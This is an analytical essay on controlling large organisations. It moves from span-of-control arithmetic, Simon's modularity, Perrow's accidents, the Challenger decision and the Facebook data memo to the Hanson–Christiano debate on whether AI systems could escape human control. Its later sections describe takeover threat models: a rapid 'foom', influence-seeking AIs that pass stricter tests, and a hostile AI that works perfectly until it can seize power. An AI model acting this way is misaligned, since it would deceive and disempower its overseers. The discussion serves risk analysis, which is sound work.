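An older argument concerns a single manager and her immediate subordinates. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas made it in 1933, in a paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) included in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. Dick behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is, which adds two more. What each thinks of the other makes six. For n subordinates the total is

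n + n(n − 1) + n(2^(n−1) − 1)

where the terms count individuals, pairs who have a view of each other, and individuals within groups. Graicunas also gave a lower count, in which each pair and each group appears only once.

| Subordinates | Relationships, full count | Relationships, lower count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 12 | 24,708 | 4,161 |

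When a manager goes from four subordinates to five, the number of staff rises by 25% but the number of relationships rises by 127%. Graicunas concluded that, unless the work is routine, nobody should supervise more than five people, and most probably no more than four.

The formula greatly overstates the burden. In *Span of Control*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Rogers (1972) points out that Graicunas ignored how often a relationship comes up and how much it matters. Twelve subordinates can form 4,083 groups of two or more, but their manager will probably meet only a few of these. The exponential growth comes entirely from counting the groups. Without them the total is n², or 144 for twelve subordinates. Graicunas also allowed that people whose work does not overlap add much less. He noted that the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct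 subordinates, but three of them ran brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

Many companies ignored the advice. Rogers cites a 1951 survey by the American Management Association in which more than half of 100 large companies had nine or more people reporting to the president. That does not prove that the presidents controlled them all closely. Sears, Roebuck, for example, put thirteen regional vice-presidents under its president so that he could not supervise them closely and would have to let them decide for themselves.

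### How modules keep complexity down

Counts like these treat every possible link as equally important. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that most complex systems in nature and society have a simpler structure, *near-decomposability*, in which parts form clusters with strong links inside each cluster and weak links between clusters. Each cluster behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour, so the details of what happens inside them hardly matter to it.

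Simon's example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with walls that insulate well between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly the same throughout each room, though the rooms still differ, and after several days it is nearly the same everywhere. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. Simon thought that departments in an organisation work much like these rooms, because most people deal regularly with only a few others. If he is right, a manager can follow a department through a few overall figures and leave the rest to its head.

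The saving is large. If 100 units are all linked to one another, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to keep track of. Now divide them into ten modules of ten, with a single link between each pair of modules. Each module has 45 internal links, which makes 450, and the modules have 45 links between them, for a total of 495. The same design can be repeated at larger sizes by treating each group of ten modules as a larger module, and so on:

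| Units | Links if all are connected | Links in nested modules of ten | Links between the ten largest modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995 | 45 |

In the modular design, the number of links per unit stays at about five however large the system grows, and the person at the top always has the same 45 links to think about. The system can therefore grow without becoming proportionally more complex, and it need not get any closer to Bar-Yam's limit.

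Modules also keep damage from spreading. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds his in one piece, and it falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable pieces of about ten parts, then combines them, so an interruption costs him only the piece in his hands. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

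The number of links is only a rough guide to complexity, since one link can matter more than all the rest. Ten departments that rarely communicate may still share a power supply or a database. Simon's result holds only if the links between modules are weak, and an organisation chart cannot show that they are.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of system failure after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His book *Normal Accidents* classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot immediately understand. Coupling is tight when a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have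 foreseen or prevented, however careful its staff.

Ashby's work helps explain why tight coupling matters. A thermostat responds to a cold flask placed in the water only when the temperature starts to fall. A regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because it uses small errors to determine what to correct. It works well if those errors stay small long enough for it to respond, but in a tightly coupled system they may grow too quickly.

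Perrow thought that adding warnings and backups, the usual remedy, made a system more complex and could cause new accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, the test of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. He concluded that people should not build systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

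Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about backups but reject his pessimism. Instead of adding backups, engineers can remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, and these methods often make a system less complex. For example, a plug that fits only the right socket prevents a wiring error without adding an alarm. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents they have not foreseen, as when they equip a ship with lifeboats without listing every way it might sink.

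A group that included Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick gave a more hopeful reply. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including two American aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system, and called them high-reliability organisations. For Roberts, an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The group attributed this reliability to agreement that safety comes first, a strong safety culture, learning from near misses and plenty of backup. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds that the people closest to a danger need the authority to act on it. If this is right, good management can keep even a complex, tightly coupled organisation under control.

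According to Dulac and colleagues, however, the organisations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how controllers hand aircraft to one another, and keeps the aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake in time. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The researchers themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, which is not true of staff in a system that is complex in Perrow's sense. Dulac and colleagues add that accident rates would be a better measure than Roberts's test, and that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

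Their reply would be circular if people called every safe system loosely coupled, because no evidence could then count against Perrow. But an observer can check for sectors and safe distances before any accident happens, so the reply is not circular for air traffic control. The case supports both Simon and Perrow, because it shows that a large system can be safe when its designers divide it into parts that hardly affect each other.

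The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, even though no such weapon had ever exploded by accident, a record that seemed to support high reliability theory. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Alarms went off at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed jets. An officer stopped them on the runway.

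Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fit the record better. A defender of high reliability theory could rightly answer that somebody caught the error every time, but at Volk Field safety depended on one man reaching the runway in time. The danger came from a link between two alarm systems and had little to do with the size of the nuclear forces. It would have existed even if the country had owned only those two bases.

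### Information that stays inside departments

Dividing an organisation into parts can keep warnings from reaching the people who make the final decisions, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued for a delay. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

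Vaughan attributed this more to what she called structural secrecy than to deliberate concealment. Each group at NASA and its contractors worked on its own part of the shuttle, judged the evidence by its own standards, and passed a summary up to people who knew less about the subject. These summaries left out doubts that might have alarmed an outsider. Structural secrecy can arise even among people who follow every rule, unlike the distortion Downs described, in which officials alter reports to protect their careers.

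Asking to see everything would not have helped the officials at the top. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time it was flying with over 3,000 waivers, each of which allowed a launch despite a possible problem that no one had fully resolved. In a list that long, the officials could not have told the fatal item from the others.

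This makes Simon's modules less reassuring. He noted himself that an outline cannot show how a detail under one heading affects a detail under another, so that information tends to get lost. At NASA, the lost information was how the temperature at the launch pad affected a seal inside a booster. A manager who follows each department through a few figures will miss such problems, which are the ones the departments are least likely to solve by themselves.

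### The Facebook data memo

In 2021, privacy engineers on the team that builds Facebook's advertising system wrote a memo warning that the company was not ready for new privacy laws coming in many countries. They wrote it for the company's leadership, according to Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight into how user data is handled*. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published parts of the leaked memo in April 2022.

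According to the engineers, the problem was that Facebook had built its data systems "with open borders". They compared users' personal data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink is a mixture of data from Facebook itself, data from other companies and sensitive details, and it flows everywhere. Nobody can put it back in the bottle or confine it to the permitted parts of the lake. The engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how their systems used data, so Facebook could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose.

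Regulators were asking for that kind of promise. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Facebook had earlier taken phone numbers that people gave to secure their accounts and used them to suggest friends and target advertisements. It stopped after journalists and academics found out. A company can reliably obey such a rule only if it knows which of its systems a phone number can reach.

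Suppose a company has 1,000 kinds of data and 1,000 programs that use data. If any program may use any kind of data, the company has a million combinations to account for. If it instead gives each kind of data and each program one permitted purpose, and blocks every mismatch, it has 2,000 labels to check. These restrictions would limit the flow of data as Simon's walls limit the flow of heat. The reduction in checks would be smaller in practice, because real data often serves several purposes.

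Facebook denied that the memo showed it was breaking the law. A spokesperson said that the memo and its ink analogy left out the company's "extensive processes and controls" for complying with privacy rules, and that the memo described technical solutions Facebook was building to extend its existing measures. Company representatives also told Motherboard that when people opted out of having data used for advertising, a marker travelled with the data to prevent that use. They conceded that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, that tracing data still relied on people more than the company wanted, and that automating this work would take significant investment.

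The company's own representatives confirmed the memo's central point. Their concession is better evidence than the memo's metaphors, because engineers who want money for a large project have a reason to make the problem sound bad. The representatives did not confirm the claim by Johnny Ryan, a privacy campaigner at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that Facebook had no control at all over its data. An opt-out marker and manual checks both provide some control, even if neither covers everything.

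Weak internal control weakens external control too, as in Downs's government offices, but here it does so even if nobody hides anything. A regulator can order Facebook to stop using phone numbers for advertising, but if Facebook cannot trace the numbers, neither can be sure that it has obeyed. A former employee who read the memo for Motherboard thought this ignorance might even protect the company, because it could plausibly claim not to know what data it had. The regulator can still fine the company up to 4% of global revenue or order it to stop a type of processing. Like the health inspector's responses, these measures work without detailed knowledge of what went wrong.

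Facebook was also enormous, with about 1.9 billion users by Engadget's figure, so this case alone cannot separate the effects of complexity from those of size. A company with a thousandth of the users and the same open systems would have much the same difficulty tracing a phone number, but it would probably also have fewer programs, and engineers who could remember what each one did. Separating the two causes would require comparing organisations of similar size and different complexity, as some researchers have tried to do with banks. The memo is evidence against the idea that large organisations naturally divide themselves into neatly separate modules. Open systems let any team build on any data, which is useful to a growing company, and Facebook began to face the full drawbacks only when regulators asked where the data went.

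## The case that large organisations stay under control

Robin Hanson thinks people control most large organisations from outside, without much idea of what happens inside them. A regulator can fine Facebook, for example, even if it cannot trace phone numbers through the company's systems. If Hanson is right, tangled internal systems and loss of control between layers of management are mainly problems for the owners.

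### Control without looking inside

Hanson argued in 2017 that firms, cities and nations stay largely under control in the ways that matter most, even though they are far more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter too. He noted that none has destroyed the world, that small organisations survive alongside big ones, and that outsiders can influence many of the big ones through elections, boards of directors and voting shares.

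The people who set up an organisation have good reason to keep control of it, because they lose their investment if they fail and may also face lawsuits or retaliation. Outsiders can therefore mostly ignore how they manage it and rely on law, competition, social norms and politics. Suppose a haulage firm starts dumping waste oil in a river. Prosecutors can charge the firm, its owners and its managers, and customers can hire another haulier. People who live nowhere near the river may shun the directors, and their friends will think better of them for it. Politicians may drop the firm from their coalitions, and governments may then adopt policies that hurt it. These outsiders can do all this without approving the firm's actions in advance or knowing who gave the order.

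In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that large organisations stay under control mainly because of competition. Employers and landlords can exploit people less when those people can leave, and every army faces other armies. AIs in such roles would have AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do substantial damage before its investors or government cut off its supplies. But Hanson compares this to a coup, which owners and governments already know how to guard against, and he sees no reason to fear a coup by an AI much more than one by a general. One owner's loss of control also rarely hurts other owners. Where it might, as with planes and nuclear power plants, he would rely on liability insurance.

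The army is the weakest of his examples because insurance only covers losses that somebody could pay for, which includes a plane crash but hardly a war.

In 2023 Hanson conceded that humans might find organisations run by AIs harder to control, since the AIs would be faster, more competent and culturally more distant. He thought people could tolerate losing two or four times as much to such leaders as they lose to human ones, and even an occasional coup, so long as each organisation was only a small part of the world. Ordinary firms roughly meet this condition, even though a few are very large. If one firm in a hundred, chosen at random, had a coup each year, owners would lose control of about 1% of all business in an average year. If firm sizes followed an exact Zipf law, they would lose about 7% in a year when the largest firm was among them. These figures assume that the coups are independent,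 whereas a fault shared by the ten largest firms would put 18% of business out of control at once.

### The exception for sudden growth

Hanson grants one exception, which he and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky call "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds a much better design for its AI system, and the improved system helps the team find more improvements while the rest of the world progresses far more slowly. Within hours or months, the system is better than everyone else combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or inventing things. Courts, competitors and political coalitions would then be too weak to stop it, so safety would depend on how the team had designed it at the start.

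An organisation with a millionth of the world's output needs about twenty doublings, relative to everyone else, to match the rest of the world. Doing so in three months would mean doubling every four or five days, whereas Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at fifteen years. He thinks such rapid growth very unlikely, because most innovation has come in small steps spread over many industries and places. Even the changes he ranks greatest, such as farming and industry, transformed large parts of the world together. The team behind the system would also have to keep its discovery from rivals, and the system would have to solve the coordination problems caused by its sudden size.

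Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, answered that growth trends cannot rule out a new kind of event, just as they could not show whether a single enormous bomb would kill everybody. He also thought that people's fair success in directing groups of humans is very little evidence about directing something far smarter than any human or group. A commenter under the post, apparently Hanson, objected that the system in Shapira's story becomes extremely intelligent only after it has outgrown the others, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice the early growth. Another reader responded that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities, and nothing that would halt a training run when a system acquired them.

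The same reader did not expect a hostile AI to hurt its owner's revenue before its takeover had succeeded. This is a good answer to the taxi example. The taxi firm notices a fault in its scheduler because passengers are left waiting, but a scheduler that worked perfectly until it had a better option would give no such warning.

### Christiano's fear and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control without a sudden leap. He began with the fact that measurable goals are easier to pursue than the goals people actually have. A police force, for example, can aim to reduce reported crimes instead of actual crimes. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep those that improve the measure. Automated police might suppress complaints, and automated firms might raise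 profits by manipulating their customers. People would correct each measure as it failed, until the corrections became too complicated for them to work out.

Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because good results would help it gain influence, and stricter tests might favour the systems best at passing tests. He did not know how often this would happen. At first the systems would make themselves useful. Later an automated corporation might take the money and disappear, or generals might find that the army ignored their orders. Many systems could also fail together in a crisis, a possibility that is missed if coups are assumed to be independent.

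To Hanson this looked like a claim about principals and agents. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that agency rents probably grow in proportion to the work. When an agent does twice as much, the principal loses about twice as much to imperfect control but also gains twice as much. For more capable agents to leave the principal worse off, the share lost would have to rise steeply. If the principal loses a share f of the value at first, and the value then grows m times, she is worse off only if the new share is greater than

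1 − (1 − f)/m

If 10% of the value is lost at the start, less would remain than at first only if the share lost rose above 55% when the value doubled, or above 91% when it grew tenfold.

Hanson found no economic research showing that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter. Economists have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when agents are hard to replace and when they can easily coordinate. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, or a child king or queen, who needs people to manage their fortune or kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers, and Hanson suspected the opposite. Anyone who thinks AI is different should have to explain why.

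One reader objected that a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot compare clever agents with dull ones. Hanson's claim also assumes "all else equal", but a much smarter agent can probably hide more of what it does, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make delegation harder. On the other hand, copying an AI is far easier than training another expert, so AI agents may be easier to replace and earn smaller rents.

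### Why the research transfers poorly to AI

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the research and consulted several economists who work on contracts. Christiano told them that his story did not require unusually high rents. He expected ordinary rents to accumulate until AIs had more influence over the future than humans. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that goes to AIs rises from 10% to 60%. Humans then have 400 instead of 90, but their share has fallen from 90% to 40%. Hanson was arguing about the amount humans have, while Christiano was mostly worried about their share.

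The worst harm in Christiano's story is also not a rent in the economic sense. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the employer is worse off for having hired her, but no model of shirking would include that loss.

Carlier and Davidson gave several reasons why the research says little about AI in either direction. It hardly ever deals with a principal who is less capable than the agent; after an extensive search they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was the more limited. The results are also fragile, because each model describes one narrow kind of task, and a small change in its assumptions can make a quite different contract the best one. Most models take it for granted that a court will enforce whatever the parties agree, which might not be true of an AI more powerful than the police. (Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon stop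 using AIs that they could not hold to a contract, though a reader found this debatable.)

Economists also usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes the accidents many people fear from AI. Carlier and Davidson borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does so very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. If the principal in the model knows about the catalyst beforehand, there is no accident to study, and if she doesn't, the disaster follows directly from assuming she doesn't know, so nobody learns anything from the model.

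Hanson replied that people can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory, and that real employers are also unaware of many things their staff might do, yet models of agency describe real employers well enough to be useful. He added that he had never called the research strong evidence against high rents, and had only said who should bear the burden of proof. This describes his 2019 post fairly, but it makes the post less reassuring. Only two papers are known on the case in question, so the lack of a finding that smarter agents are worse is weak evidence that they are not.

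### Kings and their guardians

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered the example of the rich child with historical cases. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Economists study delegation where courts punish the worst abuses, so their evidence doesn't include betrayals like these. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from abusing their position.

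Readers pointed out that Armstrong had picked only the failures, and that advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. Finding out whether a large gap in ability is dangerous would require comparing how often children and adults lost their thrones, which Armstrong's examples do not allow. The examples also do not show whether a less intelligent guardian would have been safer, which was Hanson's question.

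The objection doesn't refute his main point. The owner of a modern company can trust a much cleverer manager largely because a court would side with her, and Edward V had no such court. Carlier and Davidson reached a similar view, suggesting that rulers killed by their own guards might be a better guide to AI than contracts are.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman argues that people have already built superhuman machines and live under them, in the form of states and corporations. He starts from the image of the state as an automaton, a giant artificial man, in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Runciman thinks modern states and corporations do things that nobody can explain by the thoughts and actions of their members alone, and they work in much the same way whoever staffs them. They have made people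 richer and safer, but, he writes, "we cannot be sure these devices remain under our control". He argues that if war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have ended it.

Runciman writes that large organisations have not yet entirely escaped their human origins, though thinking machines may change that. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, he counts it as a great advantage that individuals cannot easily capture a modern state (Lewis and Runciman 2023, *Lewis-Runciman transcript*). A state that no single person can redirect may still answer to voters, courts and parliaments together, so one person's inability to redirect it is poor evidence that it is out of human control.

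States have also committed the worst crimes of any organisations. When an audience member asked about the good and bad of AI, Runciman answered that the modern state is also both good and bad, and is capable of genocide. When soldiers carry out a massacre on orders, internal control has worked but external control has failed, because nobody outside stopped them. Hanson himself lists wars among the failures of the usual methods. Such cases count heavily against his claim that outsiders keep large organisations in check, since states are the largest organisations. They do not support Downs's claim that leaders lose control as an organisation grows, because in many of these cases the leaders got what they ordered.

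### How much the world's survival proves

The fact that no organisation has destroyed the world is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only a handful have ever had the means, and only since nuclear weapons arrived about 80 years ago. If the risk of a world-ending war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 45%. At 3% a year, it would still have been 9%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a negligible risk from one of 1% a year, which would more likely than not bring disaster within a century. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would have survived a world-ending war to record it.

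*Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, by the AI researcher Katja Grace, makes a similar argument to Hanson's from the record of corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, which are governments. Several governments keep large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them. No government has ruled everybody or lasted for ever, but technology could change this. Corporations may have a cleaner record only because governments would never let them own nuclear weapons. The post leaves open whether the record of governments supports or undermines the fear of AI, which seems right.

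The record is much better evidence about smaller harms than about larger ones. Millions of firms have operated for generations under law and competition without seriously harming most of their neighbours. Hanson's argument is strong for an AI system with roughly the powers of an ordinary firm.

### Corporations as a model of superintelligence

Yudkowsky thinks corporations are a poor guide to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he grants that a corporation beats individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. Adding people helps much less when one mind has to do the thinking. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than send its best player, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game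 against "the World". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes a similar distinction using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any present group.

Some differences between large organisations and a superintelligence may make organisations easier to control. Hiring more people does not make a company think faster than its people do. Outsiders can often see a mistake that a company keeps making. Its staff may help to sell cigarettes, but they would probably balk at a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. The law can also punish managers personally, so a manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison while much of the profit went to other people. A superintelligence,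 by contrast, might think much faster than its overseers, improve its own algorithms and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. AI Impacts, in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, adds that a fence can stop people from spreading but is less likely to stop software.

These differences undermine any argument that superintelligence must be safe because corporations are. Yudkowsky objects just as much to people who call corporations the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. A critic replied that the safety problem does not change suddenly when a machine surpasses humans at everything, and that a good method for keeping organisations to human aims might work on AI too. That is reasonable for systems of moderate ability. But a system can run fast or in many copies without being superintelligent, and an organisation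 of AI agents would have no human staff who could refuse to go along.

### Whether the checks need rivals of similar size

Yudkowsky also notes that every corporation operates among others of equal size, larger alliances, and governments. Hanson's four checks all rely on this. A court can punish a firm because the state behind it is stronger, customers can leave because someone else sells the same thing, and a boycott hurts because the firm needs the people who boycott it.

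States are usually more powerful than companies. The Irish Times (2023), in a review of Runciman's book, pointed out that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create. The East India Company once had its own army, but Runciman observes that even today's most powerful companies have neither an army nor a currency. He says the US Treasury stopped Facebook's planned currency, Libra. Large firms can still lobby those who check them, or grow too important to be allowed to fail. A powerful state has no higher authority to control it, so other states and its own citizens have to restrain it. This may be why failures to control states have been so much worse.

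Rivals can keep a large organisation under control even if each is smaller, provided they can act together. Under an exact Zipf law, the second, third and fourth largest firms are together slightly larger than the first, and in an economy the size of America's, all the other firms are together about fifteen times its size. But rivals must notice the danger and agree to share the burden of opposing it, and states have often failed to do this in time.

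Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute, more than anyone else, so the other owners together have roughly three times as much. But rivals can act as a check only if they would not fail together. If most of them ran copies of the same model, a fault in that model could appear in all those copies at once, leaving the other owners unable to check Google.

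## The case that size gives power over the overseers

A firm can follow its managers' orders perfectly and still escape control by the public. It may persuade legislators to soften the rules, provide a service so important that no government dares to interrupt it, or know far more about its own business than any inspector can learn. Each of these depends on a different kind of size. Lobbying takes money, a government's dependence on a firm grows with the number of people who use its services, and outsiders find it hard to follow a large staff doing complicated work. Hanson relies on law and competition, but these work only if courts and regulators can act against the firms they oversee, and very large firms may be able to prevent that.

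### Influence over the rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get it in a form that suits them. A state can do things for an industry that no firm can do for itself, such as keep out new competitors or tax a rival product. Suppose a rule would add 50 cents to every taxi ride in a city and bring each of its three taxi firms an extra million dollars a year. The firms have good reason to hire lobbyists, while a passenger who takes twenty rides a year would lose ten dollars and will probably never hear of the rule. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

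Regulatory capture should be easier in an industry with a few large firms, because three firms can agree on how to split the cost of lobbying more easily than three thousand can. But Stigler's theory does not require large firms. He also applied it to licensed occupations, where people who mostly work alone or in small businesses have persuaded states to keep newcomers out.

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, makes a similar argument about individual companies. A firm with market power has more money to spend on politics and more to lose from an unfavourable rule. It can use the influence it buys to make more money, and then buy more influence. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He writes that some of the largest corporations in 2015 had more lawyers than the US Justice Department and public relations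 offices much larger than a presidential campaign's headquarters, and that the only powers they lacked were to wage war and to detain people. He presents the circle as a risk. In a summary in Chicago Booth's *The Market Power of ‘Superstar’ Companies Is Growing*, he adds that it depends on several factors outside the market.

AIER, an American free-market research institute, replied that Zingales had overlooked the opposite possibility, in which a government controls corporations in practice without owning them. Such a firm may still escape public oversight, because voters and courts can't easily review pressure that officials apply in private.

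### What mergers do to lobbying

Large firms lobby more than small ones, but a simple comparison would mislead because a merged firm has a larger lobbying budget than either firm had before, even if their total spending stays the same. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) avoided this problem by treating firms that would later merge as one unit from the start. If one spent $200,000 and the other $100,000, the unit's spending before the merger was $300,000, and only a change from that figure counted. The study followed about 15,000 companies, mostly listed on American stock markets, from 1999 to 2017. It controlled for each unit's total revenue and, in its fuller version, for industry trends and each firm's habits over the election cycle.

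The average merger added about $140,000 a year to spending on federal lobbying. But firms choose when to merge, and whatever leads them to merge might also lead them to lobby. Cowgill and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which predicted each firm's mergers from industry-wide merger waves and gave an estimate of about $300,000 a year. In the first method, a merger added about $132,000 a year among units with above-median revenue and about $32,000 among smaller ones, though the latter increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Donations from the companies' political action committees rose by only about $8,000 a year, and not in every version of the analysis.

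A simple model explains why a merger might have this effect. Let the price of a product be

P = A + R − Q

where A is the strength of demand, Q is the total amount the firms produce, and R is the extra demand they get from a favourable rule, such as a tariff on foreign rivals. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms together earn 2/9 × (A + R − 1)², and a single merged firm earns 1/4 × (A + R − 1)². Any favour from the government is therefore worth one-eighth more to the merged firm, because two rivals would have competed part of the gain away.

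Two other explanations fit the data less well. If firms lobbied mainly to get their mergers approved, their spending should have risen before the mergers, but Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of a rise in the preceding six months. If firms were defending themselves against new political attacks, their managers should have talked more about political risk in calls with investors after a merger, but they did not.

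The study holds revenue constant, so it measures the effect of merging and not of size alone. Its raw averages give a rough idea of the effect of size. Companies that merged with another in the sample had about 8.5 times the revenue of those that did not and spent nearly 16 times as much on lobbying, or $111 per million dollars of revenue compared with $61 for the others. The two groups differ in other ways, so size may not be the reason. Lobbying is also very unequal, as 84% of the companies never lobbied. Among those that did, the average was $670,000 a year but the median was only $56,000. Cowgill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

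These sums are small for large companies, and $140,000 might pay for one more lobbyist. Spending is also an imperfect measure of influence, since lobbyists sometimes just give officials useful information. Earlier research that Cowgill and colleagues cite bears more directly on control, suggesting that politically connected firms are more likely to get government help and avoid enforcement. The evidence is fairly good that market power leads to more political activity, the first half of Zingales's circle, but weaker on how much that activity adds to market power.

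### Comparing companies with countries

People who think corporations have outgrown governments often rank the two in a single list. According to ProMarket, the advocacy group Global Justice Now reported in 2016 that 69 of the world's 100 largest economic entities were corporations. Walmart, with annual revenue of $485.9 billion, ranked above all but nine countries. CFA Institute's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm (Digest Summary)* (2018) gives a similar list for 2015, with ten companies in the top 30, each taking in more than the government of Switzerland, Norway or Russia.

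These lists compare the revenue of companies with the revenue of governments. Popular versions often replace government revenue with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which makes the comparison meaningless. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $3. Their revenues add up to $6, but GDP rises by only $3, because it counts the value each of them adds and not what they buy from one another. If the baker bought the mill and the farm, total revenue would fall to $3, even though the amount of bread stayed the same.

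Walmart is like the baker. It pays roughly three-quarters of its revenue to suppliers for the goods it sells, so at most about $120 billion of that revenue is comparable with GDP. A company's market value is even less comparable, because it reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures one year's output.

Comparing revenue with revenue avoids this mistake but is still a poor guide to power. Legislators can decide how to spend much of what a government collects, while Walmart has to pay most of its revenue to suppliers and staff to keep its shelves stocked. A government can also easily close a shop or jail its manager, and even a much richer company cannot do the same to a government. Walmart is also overseen mainly by the US government, which takes in several times as much revenue. The comparison is more useful when a large company is negotiating with a small, poor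 country that badly needs its investment.

### Dependence on a large firm

A government may hesitate to punish a firm when doing so would hurt many other people. Suppose a large bank's misconduct costs its customers $1 billion a year, but closing the bank would cost the public $50 billion as payments failed and businesses lost their credit. A threat to close the bank is hardly believable, and its managers know that. The harm from closing a bank also grows faster than the bank does. If a small bank closes, its rivals can take over its customers within days, but no rival could take on a tenth of the country's accounts. In 2008 several governments rescued large banks because letting them fail would have hurt so many others.

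The same can happen outside finance. A government whose ministries keep all their files with one cloud company will find it awkward to suspend that company's licence, even if the law allows it.

A firm's power over its overseers depends most on how hard it is to replace, and size is only a rough guide to this. The only hospital on an island may be safer from closure than a supermarket chain with a hundred times its staff. Being hard to replace protects a firm mainly against the harshest penalties. A government that cannot close a bank can still fine it, dismiss its directors or stop it from growing.

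### Who knows more about a large firm

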